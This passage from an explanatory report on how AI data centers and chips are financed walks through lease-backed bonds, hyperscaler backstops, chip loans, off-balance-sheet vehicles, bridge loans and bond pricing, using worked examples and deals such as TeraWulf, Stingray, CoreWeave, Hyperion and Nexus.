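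The tenant pays $130 million a year and the owner spends $10 million on running costs, which leaves $120 million. At a coverage ratio of 1.25, debt service is $120 million ÷ 1.25 = $96 million a year. For simplicity, the operator makes one payment at the end of each year.

| Year | Income after costs, $ millions | Interest | Principal repaid | Left for the owner | Debt remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
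| 1 | 0 | 63.0 | 0 | 0 | 900.0 |
| 2 | 120 | 63.0 | 33.0 | 24 | 867.0 |
| 3 | 120 | 60.7 | 35.3 | 24 | 831.7 |
| 4 | 120 | 58.2 | 37.8 | 24 | 793.9 |
| 5 | 120 | 55.6 | 40.4 | 24 | 753.5 |

When the bond matures, the operator has repaid only $147 million and must refinance about $753 million, with six years left on the lease. If the new lenders also charge 7% and the operator keeps paying $96 million a year, it will still owe $444 million when the lease ends. At 9%, it will owe $541 million.

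The lenders therefore need the tenant to renew the lease or a new tenant to take over the space, which is far from certain. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* warns that older data centers may need new power and cooling systems to suit newer chips, and that tenants may prefer to move to a newer, cheaper building.

If construction takes two years instead of one, the reserve pays the first year's $63 million of interest and has $48 million left for the second year. The operator is $15 million short, and the delay has probably raised the cost of the building too. If its parent company cannot cover the shortfall, the operator defaults even though it has a signed lease with a strong tenant. If the parent does cover it, the operator makes one fewer principal payment before maturity and has to refinance $794 million. It also has to refill the reserve, which takes all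 the cash that would otherwise go to the owner during the first two years of rent.

Suppose the tenant leaves at the end of year three, when the operator owes $832 million. Interest and running costs come to $68 million a year, so the $48 million reserve lasts about eight months. If the operator then finds a new tenant at 30% less rent, income after costs falls to $81 million, which no longer covers the $96 million of debt service.

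The original lenders lent 7.5 times the project's annual income. At the same multiple, new lenders would provide about $608 million, which is $224 million less than the operator owes. For the bondholders to be repaid in full, the departing tenant would have to pay at least $224 million in compensation.

### Between a construction loan and a high-yield bond

Lease-backed bonds combine features of two older kinds of debt:

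| | Bank construction loan | Lease-backed bond | Ordinary high-yield bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of money | In stages, as the lender checks progress | All at once, mostly into an account for the project | All at once, often for general use |
| Security | Land, building and contracts | Land, building, contracts and rent accounts | Often none |
| Covenants | Regular financial tests, such as minimum coverage or cash | Limits on new debt, payments to the owner and changes to the lease | Limits on new debt and payments to the owner |
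| Repayment | Often by refinancing after completion | Partly from rent, the rest at maturity | Usually all at maturity |
| Speed | Long negotiations, then a check before each payment | Days to sell, once the lease and documents are ready | Days to sell |

(Covenants are promises that restrict what a borrower may do. The table describes typical terms, and individual deals vary.)

Data center deals combine terms from project finance and real estate lending so that more kinds of lenders will recognize them, according to White & Case. Project finance, the usual way to fund power plants and pipelines, relies on regular financial tests, while real estate lenders often claim a project's spare cash. Selling the debt as a bond also brings in insurers, asset managers and pension funds.

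The main attraction for the operator is easier access to the money. TeraWulf's chief financial officer, Patrick Fleury, told McMorrow and Franklin that the bond let the company avoid the slow reviews that banks carry out before releasing each installment of a construction loan.

The operator pays interest on money it does not yet need. TeraWulf's subsidiary owed $248 million a year in interest on $3.2 billion from the first day. If half of the money sat unused for a year and earned 4%, the early borrowing would have cost the company about $60 million. Bondholders also can't stop lending if the project goes badly, as a bank can, because they have already handed over their money.

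A bank loan can still be useful at the start. TeraWulf's March 2026 filing describes a $500 million loan for another data center, in Hawesville, Kentucky. TeraWulf can draw the money as it needs it, at an interest rate of 2.75 percentage points over SOFR. It has to repay the loan within 364 days and keep $100 million of liquidity, which can include money from the loan. Core Scientific, another data center company, repaid a similar loan with part of the money from a 2026 bond. Operators that cannot get a bank loan can borrow from private credit funds, which typically charge 1.5 to 2 percentage points more, according to White & Case.

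### TeraWulf's $3.2 billion bond

TeraWulf's main tenant was Fluidstack, which builds and runs computing systems for AI. On August 13, 2025, Fluidstack signed two ten-year leases for more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in upstate New York. TeraWulf expected to finish the buildings in two phases in 2026. Most of the capacity will go to Anthropic, according to McMorrow and Franklin.

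Lenders would have had to trust Fluidstack to pay the rent for ten years, so Google agreed to backstop some of Fluidstack's obligations. In return, TeraWulf gave Google warrants to buy about 41 million TeraWulf shares for one cent each, according to TeraWulf's August 2025 filing.

Fluidstack soon rented more space, bringing its total commitment to $6.7 billion over ten years, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack* from Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised TeraWulf on the financing. Google raised its backstop to $3.2 billion and received warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf.

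In October 2025, the subsidiary WULF Compute sold $3.2 billion of bonds, the same amount as the backstop. The bonds pay 7.75% interest and are due in 2030. Investors ordered more than $10 billion of them, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Moody's rated the bonds Ba2 and Fitch rated them BB, which are two levels below investment grade and far below Google's own rating, despite Google's support.

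TeraWulf (2025) listed four kinds of security for the bondholders:

- nearly all the assets of WULF Compute and its subsidiaries
- the shares in WULF Compute, which would let bondholders sell the whole business at once
- a "lockbox" account belonging to Fluidstack, which directs its lease payments to the bondholders
- Google's warrants, until TeraWulf finished the buildings

TeraWulf also promised to provide any extra money that WULF Compute needed to complete the buildings on time.

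Fleury said TeraWulf was in effect relying on Google's balance sheet to borrow, and that the low interest rate made the project viable. A rough calculation supports this. Fluidstack's commitment averages $670 million a year. Repaying $3.2 billion in equal payments over ten years at 7.75% would take $472 million a year, leaving about $198 million for running costs, taxes and profit. At 15.5%, double that rate, the payments would be $650 million a year, leaving only about $20 million.

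The bond matures in 2030, about six years before the leases end, so WULF Compute will probably have to refinance much of the debt on whatever terms lenders offer at that time.

### What a backstop covers

Google made a promise to the landlord about Fluidstack's leases but did not guarantee TeraWulf's bonds. If Fluidstack misses a payment or becomes insolvent, Google can either pay the termination fee set out in the lease or pay the overdue rent and take over as tenant. It will presumably choose whichever is cheaper. Bondholders should be reasonably safe either way, since they have a claim on the fee and on the rent.

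The backstop has several gaps, the largest of which is that it doesn't cover construction. It takes effect only when each lease begins, after TeraWulf has finished the building. If TeraWulf never finishes it, Fluidstack owes no rent and Google owes nothing.

Until then, bondholders have Google's warrants as security. But a serious failure at Lake Mariner would probably lower TeraWulf's share price, and with it the value of the warrants, just when bondholders needed them. TeraWulf's promise to fund any shortfall has the same weakness, because the failure would also hurt TeraWulf.

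Some completion guarantees are also capped. In December 2025, TeraWulf announced a $1.3 billion bond sale by Flash Compute, part of a joint venture with Fluidstack in Abernathy, Texas. The venture's owners promised at most $100 million to finish the buildings, about 8% of the bond, and TeraWulf said this promise did not guarantee the bonds themselves. A cost overrun of more than $100 million would leave the project short of money.

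The backstop may also be too small to cover interest. Google's $3.2 billion matches the principal of the WULF Compute bonds, and its $1.3 billion for Abernathy, reported in Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack*, matches the principal of the Flash Compute bonds. If the termination fee equaled only the principal, bondholders would need another source for any unpaid interest, and a reserve can cover some of it. Interest on the WULF Compute bonds is $124 million every six months.

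### Stingray's $810 million bond

Cipher's arrangement was simpler because its tenant belongs to Amazon. On March 20, 2026, an Amazon subsidiary leased the Stingray data center in Andrews, Texas, and Amazon itself provided a limited guarantee of the payments. The 15-year lease covers 100 megawatts, according to The Next Web's *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*.

Cipher's subsidiary Stingray Compute agreed to sell the bonds on June 8 and completed the sale a week later. The banks, led by Morgan Stanley, first suggested a yield of about 6.25%. The bonds sold with a 6% coupon at a price of 99.75, which gives a yield of about 6.06%. Morgan Stanley's Cody Gunsch reported ninefold demand, which would mean about $7.3 billion of orders.

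Cipher Digital's June 2026 filing includes the indenture, the contract that sets out the bondholders' rights. Stingray planned to spend the bond proceeds on the remaining construction costs and an $83 million reserve. It also planned to use them to return $61.5 million of Cipher's investment before the building was finished.

The indenture requires separate accounts for the bond proceeds, the rent, the reserve and any payment Amazon makes for ending the lease. Stingray can spend the bond proceeds on construction at any time, without waiting for lenders to approve each stage.

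#### How Stingray repays the debt

Once Amazon is paying full rent, Stingray has to repay enough principal every six months to bring the coverage ratio to 1.25. If Stingray's income falls, its principal payment falls too, and it defaults only if it misses a payment or breaks another term. In the usual bank loan test, by contrast, a borrower fails when its ratio drops too low.

After construction, Stingray must keep $45 million in reserve, enough for one payment of interest and principal. Interest on $810 million is $24.3 million every six months, so the principal payment should be about $20.7 million. At a ratio of 1.25, Stingray must expect to earn about $56 million every six months after running costs, or $112 million a year.

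The initial reserve covers three interest payments and one principal payment, so Stingray probably expects to start repaying principal in December 2027. If it then pays $45 million every six months, it will still owe about $650 million, or 80% of what it borrowed, when the bond matures in June 2031.

This is less worrying for Stingray than in the worked example, because its lease is longer than ten years. In 2031, Amazon should still have about 11 years of rent left to pay. At 6% interest, Stingray could repay the remaining $650 million in a little under ten years with the same payments. At 9%, it would take about 12 years, slightly longer than the time left on the lease.

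#### Weak points in the contract

Late completion is not a default under the indenture. This gives Cipher time to fix a problem, but bondholders cannot demand their money back just because the building is a year late. They have to wait until Stingray misses a payment or loses the lease. Meanwhile, they depend on the reserve and on Cipher's promise to fund completion, which has no stated cap.

Stingray can also borrow more against the same property to build additional data centers. If the new debt shares the bondholders' claim and the new building has a tenant, the building must have an expected coverage ratio of at least 1.25, and its tenant or backstop provider must have a high credit rating. The existing bondholders would still have to share their security with the new lenders if Stingray defaulted. Stingray can keep a smaller reserve if any one of the main rating agencies gives the bonds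 an investment-grade rating.

### How a lease can end early

The lease determines when a tenant may leave and what it must pay. Fluidstack's leases include a termination fee, and Stingray's indenture provides for damages that Amazon might owe if its lease ended early. A tenant may also be able to cancel if the landlord breaks the agreement.

Leases for unfinished buildings commonly let the tenant cancel if the landlord misses a final delivery date. The warrant agreement between TeraWulf and Google refers to an "Outside Completion Date", after which Google can use its warrants even if the lease hasn't begun. If Fluidstack can cancel at that point, the greatest danger of a long delay is that bondholders would lose the tenant before Google's backstop had started.

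Stingray generally needs the consent of holders of 75% of the bonds to end or change Amazon's lease. It does not need consent to terminate the lease for cause, or to make changes that it judges in good faith would not seriously harm bondholders.

If the lease or Amazon's guarantee ends, Stingray has six months to find a suitable replacement. It gets another six months if it has a preliminary agreement with a new tenant, a full reserve and enough cash to keep operating. It does not have to refill the reserve during the search. If it misses the deadline, holders of 30% of the bonds can demand immediate repayment of the full amount.

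Few companies would qualify as a replacement tenant. The new tenant, or a company that guarantees its rent, needs ratings from two agencies that are at least as high as the lower of Amazon's rating and AA- (Aa3 at Moody's). Holders of a majority of the bonds can approve a weaker tenant, and they might do so if the West Texas building would otherwise sit empty.

Any large termination payment goes into a separate account. Stingray can use the money for other purposes if it finds a suitable tenant, but otherwise it must offer to buy back bonds at face value. The bondholders' losses would then depend on how much Amazon had paid and what a buyer would offer for the data center without a tenant.

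### The deals that followed

TeraWulf's bond became a model for other operators. Cipher paid 7.125% interest a month later (Cipher Compute, *7.125% Senior Secured Notes due 2030 Indenture*, 2025) and 6.125% in February (Black Pearl Compute, *6.125% Senior Secured Notes due 2031 Indenture*, 2026). One subsidiary of Applied Digital paid 9.25% in November, and another paid 7% in June, the day after Stingray completed its sale (Applied Digital, *7.000% Senior Secured Notes due 2031 Indenture*, 2026). The law firm Milbank (2026) advised on two bond sales by Hut 8, which develops power and data center sites.

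| Parent company | Date | Amount, $ billions | Coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | October 2025 | 3.2 | 7.75% |
| Cipher | November 2025 | – | 7.125% |
| Applied Digital | November 2025 | – | 9.25% |
| TeraWulf and Fluidstack | December 2025 | 1.3 | 7.25% |
| Cipher | February 2026 | – | 6.125% |
| Hut 8 | May 2026 | 3.25 | – |
| Cipher (Stingray) | June 2026 | 0.81 | 6% |
| Applied Digital | June 2026 | – | 7% |
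| Hut 8 | July 2026 | 4.25 | – |
| Core Scientific | 2026 | about 3.3 | – |

Cipher and Applied Digital both paid lower coupons in June than in November. Investors may have become more comfortable with these bonds, but coupons also depend on the tenants and the general level of interest rates.

Gunsch's count of about 15 deals in late June covered only sales to high-yield investors. Three weeks later, McMorrow and Franklin reported that Morgan Stanley alone had sold more than $40 billion of construction bonds since TeraWulf's sale. The five later sales with known amounts in the table average about $2.6 billion, so $40 billion would be 15 or 16 deals of that size. That is broadly consistent with Gunsch's count, though Morgan Stanley's total may include investment-grade bonds. The $15 billion sale planned for the Google-backed data center in Texas would be larger than any in the table.

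Hut 8's lease-backed bond in May was, according to Milbank, the first investment-grade bond for a data center project with a single owner. It covered 95% of the project's cost, which implies a total cost of about $3.4 billion, with only about $170 million from other sources. A better rating attracts more buyers, but an owner with so little of its own money at stake has less to lose if the project fails.

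William Graham, the Morgan Stanley banker whose team designed the TeraWulf bond, predicted that bonds for AI infrastructure would eventually make up most of each year's new high-yield debt. His bank earns fees from that growth. The bond structure is also spreading to Asia and Europe. Morgan Stanley has also arranged loans against the chips inside data centers, and these loans rely on customers' contracts much as the bonds do.

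JPMorgan has been more selective. In July, its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank had looked at the loan terms for some data center deals and decided not to take part. Some of Morgan Stanley's other competitors were wary because they did not want to become the best-known lender to data centers, which many local communities opposed.

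## Loans against chips, and borrowing through separate companies

A lease-backed bond usually pays for a data center's land, building and power equipment, but not for the chips. The chips often belong to another company, which rents the building and sells computing power to AI laboratories and other customers. William Graham of Morgan Stanley compared the chip to a Ferrari that needs somewhere to park, according to 华尔街见闻.

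Some AI debt pays for chips, or for data centers that hyperscalers own jointly with outside investors. Banks sell much of this debt to loan funds, insurers and private credit firms, which lend outside the public bond market. McMorrow and Franklin reported in July that AI financings that once raised a few billion dollars now raise $10 billion to $20 billion or more. Morgan Stanley had just advised the chip designer Broadcom on a $35 billion deal to finance chips.

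### Why chip loans have to be repaid quickly

A building can last for decades and take a new tenant when the first one leaves. Chips lose value much faster because newer models do the same work more cheaply. A single loan for both would be repaid too slowly for the chips or too fast for the rent. The landlord also collects rent under a contract of ten years or more, while the owner of the chips typically sells computing power under contracts of three to six years.

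Most of these sales use take-or-pay contracts, which require the customer to pay for the computing power it has reserved even if it does not use it. This protects lenders if the customer needs less than it expected, but does little for them if the customer runs out of money or the chip owner fails to deliver the service. McMorrow and Franklin found that lenders look mainly at who has signed the contract and treat the chips as extra security.

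Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of chips and borrows $800 million of the price at 8%. It repays the loan in five yearly payments of $200 million, including interest. A customer has agreed to pay $320 million a year for five years, and running costs are $60 million a year, which leaves $260 million to cover each loan payment. The table compares the debt with what the chips might sell for if they lose 30% or 40% of their value every year.

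| End of year | Debt remaining, $ millions | Chips' value, falling 30% a year | Chips' value, falling 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 664 | 700 | 600 |
| 2 | 516 | 490 | 360 |
| 3 | 357 | 343 | 216 |
| 4 | 186 | 240 | 130 |
| 5 | 0 | 168 | 78 |

If the chips lose 30% of their value a year, lenders could sell them at any point and get nearly all their money back. At 40%, lenders would lose $156 million if the customer failed after two years. Slower repayment would make that loss larger. The operator in the earlier lease-backed example still owed 84% of its debt after five years, which would be far too much for a lender whose security was five-year-old chips.

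### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, took out two chip loans in the spring of 2026. Morgan Stanley and MUFG arranged both. The loans are delayed-draw, which means CoreWeave takes the money in stages as it installs the equipment. So unlike TeraWulf with its bond, CoreWeave avoids paying full interest on money it does not yet need.

The terms below come from CoreWeave for the March loan and CoreWeave (2026) for the May loan. McMorrow and Franklin identified the types of customer.

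| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Customers | A hyperscaler | Two AI laboratories |
| Ratings | A3 and A (low) | Ba2 and BB+ |
| Floating interest rate | SOFR + 2.25% | SOFR + 4.50% |
| Time to maturity | About 6 years | About 5.5 years |
| Lenders | Blackstone, with banks, asset managers and insurers | Investors in the public loan market |

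The difference of 225 basis points costs $22.5 million a year for every $1 billion borrowed, or about $70 million a year on the full $3.1 billion. The cost shrinks as CoreWeave repays the debt. If CoreWeave repaid $1 billion of principal in five equal yearly installments, the wider spread would cost $67.5 million in total.

CoreWeave runs the equipment in both cases, so the customers probably explain most of the gap in spreads. Moody's rated the March loan five levels higher, so insurers that need investment-grade debt could buy it. Market conditions may also have changed between March and May, but that is unlikely to explain a spread twice as wide.

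The March loan is non-recourse. If it goes unpaid, the lenders can take the assets of the CoreWeave subsidiary that borrowed the money, but they have no claim on the rest of the company. The subsidiary can borrow about $7.5 billion at first, and the remaining $1 billion once the equipment is running steadily.

In May, the banks sold a chip loan to a wide range of investors for the first time, in a form that lenders can trade. Graham put demand at nearly $20 billion, more than six times the size of the loan. The banks cut the spread by 50 basis points during the sale, which saves CoreWeave up to $15.5 million a year. Lambda, a smaller cloud company, borrowed $926 million for chips over 4.4 years at 3 percentage points above SOFR, according to debtserious in *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*. That is between CoreWeave's two rates.

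#### When the loan outlasts the contract

CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6 billion in August, on looser terms. The loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts backing it average only three. In CoreWeave's earlier loans of this kind, the contracts ran until the debt was due, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). The law firm, which worked for CoreWeave, took the change as a sign that lenders were confident about long-term demand for chips.

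They may be, but they are also taking a new risk. In the example above, the company still owes $357 million, or 45% of the loan, after three years. If its contract ended then, it would have to find customers for three-year-old chips. It could accept fees up to 19% lower and still make its loan payments. If new customers paid half as much, it would have $100 million a year left after running costs, but its loan payments would be $200 million.

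The lenders do not seem to have asked for much in return. JPMorgan, which led the sale, offered the loan at 4.25 to 4.50 percentage points above SOFR, according to Octus' *Americas Leveraged Finance Weekly*. That was about the same as in May. Lenders were also to pay $99 for every $100 of debt. If CoreWeave repays the loan evenly over five years, that discount is worth about a third of a percentage point a year to lenders.

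AI laboratories may have to pay more when they borrow for chips themselves. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026) repeated a social media post saying that Anthropic was offering Blackstone more than 10%. This is weak evidence, but the rate is plausible. KBRA had rated Anthropic BB+, one level below investment grade, in June. CoreWeave's March loan had a floating-rate part and a fixed-rate part, with the fixed rate at about 5.9%. If both parts cost the same, the matching swap rate was about 3.65%, and CoreWeave's May loan would have cost a little over 8% at a fixed rate.

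Chip lenders now depend heavily on a few young companies. Raj Joshi of Moody's told the Financial Times that he was watching the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI closely, and that an investment cycle of this size had no precedent.

### Hyperion and debt that stays off the balance sheet

Hyperscalers can borrow directly at low interest rates, but some also finance data centers through special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that they only partly own. In October 2025, Meta and the private credit firm Blue Owl Capital announced a $30 billion deal to finance Hyperion, a five-gigawatt data center in Louisiana. Morgan Stanley led a $27 billion debt package for the project. If both figures describe the same financing, about 90% of the money was debt.

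According to White & Case, the hyperscaler and the private credit firm in such ventures usually set up a holding company together, and the private credit firm takes the majority stake. In Hyperion, Blue Owl is the majority owner and Meta the minority owner. The holding company owns a second company, which holds the land and equipment. The venture, not Meta, borrows the money and owes it to the lenders.

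Meta is mainly the tenant, and its rent pays the lenders. Hyperscalers in these ventures usually also pay for construction delays and overruns, which Google's backstop for TeraWulf did not cover. If Meta has accepted those terms, Hyperion's lenders depend on it from the start.

#### What Meta's accounts show

A company's accounts must include the debt of any company it controls. A minority owner without control records only the value of its stake. Once a lease begins, the tenant records a liability for the rent it has promised to pay. Under US accounting rules, that liability excludes optional renewal periods unless the tenant is reasonably certain to renew.

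The length of the lease can therefore greatly change the liability a hyperscaler records. Suppose a vehicle borrows $27 billion at 6.5% and needs $2.5 billion of rent a year to repay it over 20 years. At a discount rate of 5%, the hyperscaler records a liability of about $31 billion if it signs a 20-year lease. If it signs for four years with options to renew, it records about $9 billion, though it may still intend to stay for 20 years.

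Lenders to a 20-year project with only a four-year lease will want the hyperscaler to promise to cover much of their loss if it leaves early. The company normally discloses such a promise in the notes to its accounts, and records a liability of comparable size only if it is likely to have to pay.

In March 2026, the BIS called these arrangements "shadow borrowing." By its account, a hyperscaler replaces a large upfront investment with years of operating expenses, and most of the related debt stays off its balance sheet. Yet the lenders rely on the hyperscaler's lease payments, and often on its guarantees, so the obligation is much like debt. The vehicles usually sell their debt privately, to private credit funds and other large investors. Banks also give the vehicles credit lines, so a vehicle that has trouble refinancing could pass the problem on to its banks.

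The comparison with debt is fair, but the $27 billion loan overstates what Meta owes if Meta can leave. The other owners' equity would take the first losses, and a guarantee may have a cap. An analyst who wants to add Hyperion to Meta's debt needs to know how long Meta must pay rent and how much it would owe if it left.

This borrowing can also cost more. White & Case puts the usual premium for private credit at 1.5 to 2 percentage points over a bank construction loan, or $405 million to $540 million a year on $27 billion. A hyperscaler may accept some extra cost to keep its reported debt low and leave investors room to buy its own bonds. An insurer that has reached its limit on Meta debt may be able to buy the vehicle's debt if it counts the vehicle as a separate borrower. A more careful insurer would count the two debts against the same limit, since Meta pays the interest on both.

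Some borrowers have used tenants' promises to pay rent to raise more than a project costs. *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (Callanan and Seligson, 2025) describes one that wanted a loan for 150% of the construction cost. Even if the lender could later sell the building for its full construction cost, it would recover only two-thirds of the loan and would need the rent to repay the rest.

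### The Nexus bridge loan

A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt. It lets construction begin before banks have found bond buyers. Most of the $15 billion of debt for Anthropic's Texas campus is a bridge loan. Colliander reported that Morgan Stanley's group lined up the $14 billion loan in July 2026 for the developer, Nexus Data Centers, along with a revolving credit line, which Nexus can draw, repay and draw again.

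The campus, in Hubbard, will have its own gas-fired power plant of up to 1.6 gigawatts, so Nexus will not have to wait for a connection to the Texas grid. But lenders have to assess a power plant as well as a data center. Meta's Project Walleye, which also has its own power supply, had to offer investors a higher yield for this reason, according to 华尔街见闻. The $15 billion does not cover the chips, which Google will supply with separate financing.

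#### What Google guaranteed

Google agreed to cover Anthropic's obligations under four data center leases and the related power contracts if Anthropic did not pay, according to 第一财经's *谷歌担保背书 Anthropic得州数据中心正洽谈融资150 亿美元* (2026). One person familiar with the talks said Google had promised only the minimum the banks needed to complete the deal. In return, Google was expected to receive about 20% of the project, as Tolomia's *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan* (2026) also reported.

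The Next Web's *A $1.3bn loan will help build a Texas data centre for Anthropic* (2026) instead described Google as guaranteeing the senior debt, which would be a much stronger promise. The narrower version is more likely because the banks expected a rating below investment grade, and agencies would normally give debt that Google had fully guaranteed a rating close to Google's own. As with TeraWulf, Google's support begins only when the data center is finished.

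The analysis firm Global Data Center Hub, which Colliander cited, argued that the banks were really lending against Google's balance sheet. This is a good description of the lending once the campus is finished, but during construction the banks are lending to Nexus, which has never built a campus before.

A second loan of about $1.3 billion does give the senior lenders some protection. The largest lender on that loan is Eagle Point Credit Management, an investment firm that manages about $14 billion. Eagle Point calls it a "HoldCo" loan, meaning the borrower is a parent company of the project. A HoldCo lender normally gets paid only from what is left after the project pays its senior debt. The loan is about 8% of the whole package, so it could absorb losses of that size, on top of whatever the owners have invested, before the banks lost anything.

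In about September 2025, Eagle Point began work on a much smaller deal, a $150 million senior loan against the land in Hubbard. Eagle Point and Nexus then enlarged and reworked the plan several times.

#### If bond buyers do not come

Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing* reported that the refinancing was expected in the fall. Besides selling bonds, the banks might sell part of the debt in the market for lower-rated corporate loans. Nexus would first have to get a credit rating.

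If investors refuse to buy, the banks are left with a loan against a half-built campus and power plant, and a claim on leases that probably bring in no rent yet. They can wait, or offer the debt at a discount. If they sold $14 billion of debt at 97 cents on the dollar, for example, they would lose $420 million before counting their fees.

The debt might become safer if the banks wait to sell it, because Google's guarantee takes effect when Nexus finishes the campus. The debt might then earn a better rating and sell at a lower yield. But the banks would have to hold up to $15 billion of debt for one project until then, which leaves them less room to lend to others. This gives them a reason to sell while the debt is at its riskiest, when bond buyers have reason to ask for a higher yield than Google's involvement might suggest.

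### Loans the banks could not quickly sell

Banks had already struggled with loans for data centers leased to Oracle. The largest was a $38 billion package for sites in Texas and Wisconsin. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* reported that major banks were reaching their internal limits on this kind of risk. In March, some lenders said in Project Finance International's *DC deals go short* that they feared data centers would take over their entire loan books. Anyone trying to resell such loans was finding few buyers.

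A bank that cannot sell a loan may still be able to pass on some of the risk. It might pay investors a yearly fee to cover the first $100 million of losses on $1 billion of loans. The loans stay on the bank's books, but regulators may let the bank hold less capital against them. Several lenders used such deals to reduce their data center risk.

Banks also responded by lending for shorter periods. Morgan Stanley gave Core Scientific a one-year loan of $500 million, which could grow to $1 billion, at an interest rate 2.5 percentage points above SOFR. The Oracle package could run for six years. With a one-year loan, the bank gets its money back sooner, but only if the borrower can find another lender.

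JPMorgan and MUFG eventually found lenders for nearly all of the $38 billion in Oracle loans. By late May, they had less than $1 billion left to place, according to AllMind's *JPMorgan, MUFG near completion of Oracle’s $38 billion data center loan*. In August, the Financial Times wrote that banks had spent months seeking buyers for more than $50 billion of Oracle-linked construction debt. This sum probably includes the $38 billion, so the amount still unsold that month was probably smaller. The banks' difficulty was how long the sale took, because they could not lend the same money elsewhere while they looked for buyers.

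### The autumn, and the Nexus sale

Conditions were worse by the time Nexus was due to refinance. In early August, the Texas governor ordered a pause on new data center approvals until an audit was complete, according to a Reuters headline listed in *8.5.26* (datacenterfervor, 2026). The order may not have affected buildings already under construction in Hubbard, but it could delay later phases of the campus.

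In October, lenders were asking for high interest rates and a provision tied to credit ratings on $5 billion of debt for another Anthropic-backed project, in Norway. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, saw this as a sign of nervousness. Then technology shares fell, and opposition to data centers became an issue in the November US elections. Banks and loan investors tightened their terms even for projects with a hyperscaler's guarantee, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report. Some smaller cloud companies shelved bond sales.

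A week later, the Financial Times reported that banks were selling debt tied to data centers and chips to reduce their risk, and that public opposition threatened to stop large projects. Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026) summarized the report. A bank selling in November had to compete with others trying to do the same.

Nexus does not appear to have completed its bond sale by early December, though this does not prove that investors rejected it. The banks meant to hold the sale only after Nexus had drawn the loan, and a builder may take many months to draw $14 billion. But the fall refinancing that Octus described seems to have been delayed, and until it happens the banks bear most of the construction risk they had planned to sell.

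## Setting the price and judging whether a sale succeeded

Banks can nearly always sell a hyperscaler's bonds if the spread is wide enough, but it is hard to find the narrowest spread at which investors will buy the whole amount and not regret it a month later. It is also hard to judge afterwards whether the banks found it. Meta sold $25 billion of bonds in April 2026 and $15 billion in November, and both times investors ordered almost four times as much as it sold. But the spread on its longest November bond was nearly 0.9 percentage points wider than in April.

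### From fair value to the final spread

A bank starts by estimating fair value, the spread at which the new bond would trade if it already existed. The best evidence is usually the borrower's existing bonds. Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) lists the spreads over US government bonds (Treasuries) on the $30 billion of debt that Meta sold on October 30, 2025:

| Maturity | Spread in basis points |
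|---|---|
| 5 years | 50 |
| 7 years | 70 |
| 10 years | 78 |
| 20 years | 88 |
| 30 years | 98 |
| 40 years | 110 |

Suppose Meta had wanted to sell a 15-year bond soon afterwards, and these spreads had not changed. Fifteen years is halfway between ten and twenty, so fair value would have been about 83 basis points. The bank might adjust this slightly, for example if the existing bonds were hard to trade.

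The bank then adds the new-issue concession, the extra spread that persuades investors to buy the new bond instead of an old one. A fund can buy a few million dollars of existing bonds whenever it likes, but a large sale needs many funds to find cash on the same day. With a concession of 5 basis points, the 15-year bond would pay

83 + 5 = 88 basis points.

The banks would open above 88 basis points, perhaps at 115, then collect orders and cut the spread in one or two steps. In November 2026, the banks selling Meta's bond due in 2056 opened at about 250 basis points and finished at 220, according to 观点网's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026).

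A bank has less evidence for setting the price when a company has never borrowed in the currency of the sale. Before Meta's first euro sale, the banks could estimate its spread from Alphabet's euro bonds and from how much more Meta paid than Alphabet to borrow in dollars. An estimate like this is less certain, which is a good reason to open with a generous spread.

### What a basis point costs

Meta's spread rose by roughly 90 basis points between April and November. On $1 billion of debt, an extra 90 basis points costs the borrower $9 million a year. Over 30 years that is $270 million, or about $112 million in today's money at a discount rate of 7%.

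The spread matters much more to the company than the banks' fees. *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta paid its banks €19.5 million on its €9 billion sale in November. A concession of 18 basis points on the same amount would cost €16.2 million a year, so a pricing mistake of that size would cost Meta more than the entire fee within 15 months.

### The number of orders

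The figure that banks and journalists quote most often is the cover, which is total orders divided by the size of the sale. Meta's cover barely changed over three dollar sales:

| Meta's dollar sales | Amount, $ billions | Peak orders, $ billions | Cover | 30-year spread, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 | 98 |
| April 2026 | 25 | 96 | 3.8 | about 130 |
| November 2026 | 15 | 58 | 3.9 | 220 |

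(The April spread assumes that 观点网 compared bonds of the same maturity.)

Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reported in April that nearly all of the sale's six parts carried wider spreads than in October. By November the 30-year spread had more than doubled in a little over a year. Meta's ratings were still Aa3 from Moody's and AA- from S&P, so an investor could not have learned from the ratings or the cover how much the price had changed.

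Between April and November, the orders and the size of the sale both fell by about 40%, so the cover stayed the same. A company can keep its cover high by selling less, and investors may also order less when they expect a smaller sale. Some investors may also have held money back for the euro sale Meta had planned for the next day.

The peak also overstates demand at the final price. Investors probably placed most of the $58 billion of orders while the banks were still offering wider spreads, such as 250 basis points on the longest bond. Fewer of them likely wanted the bonds at 220 basis points.

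#### Why investors ask for more than they want

Investors inflate their orders because they expect to receive only part of them. With an expected cover of 3.9, an investor who wants $50 million of bonds has to ask for $195 million.

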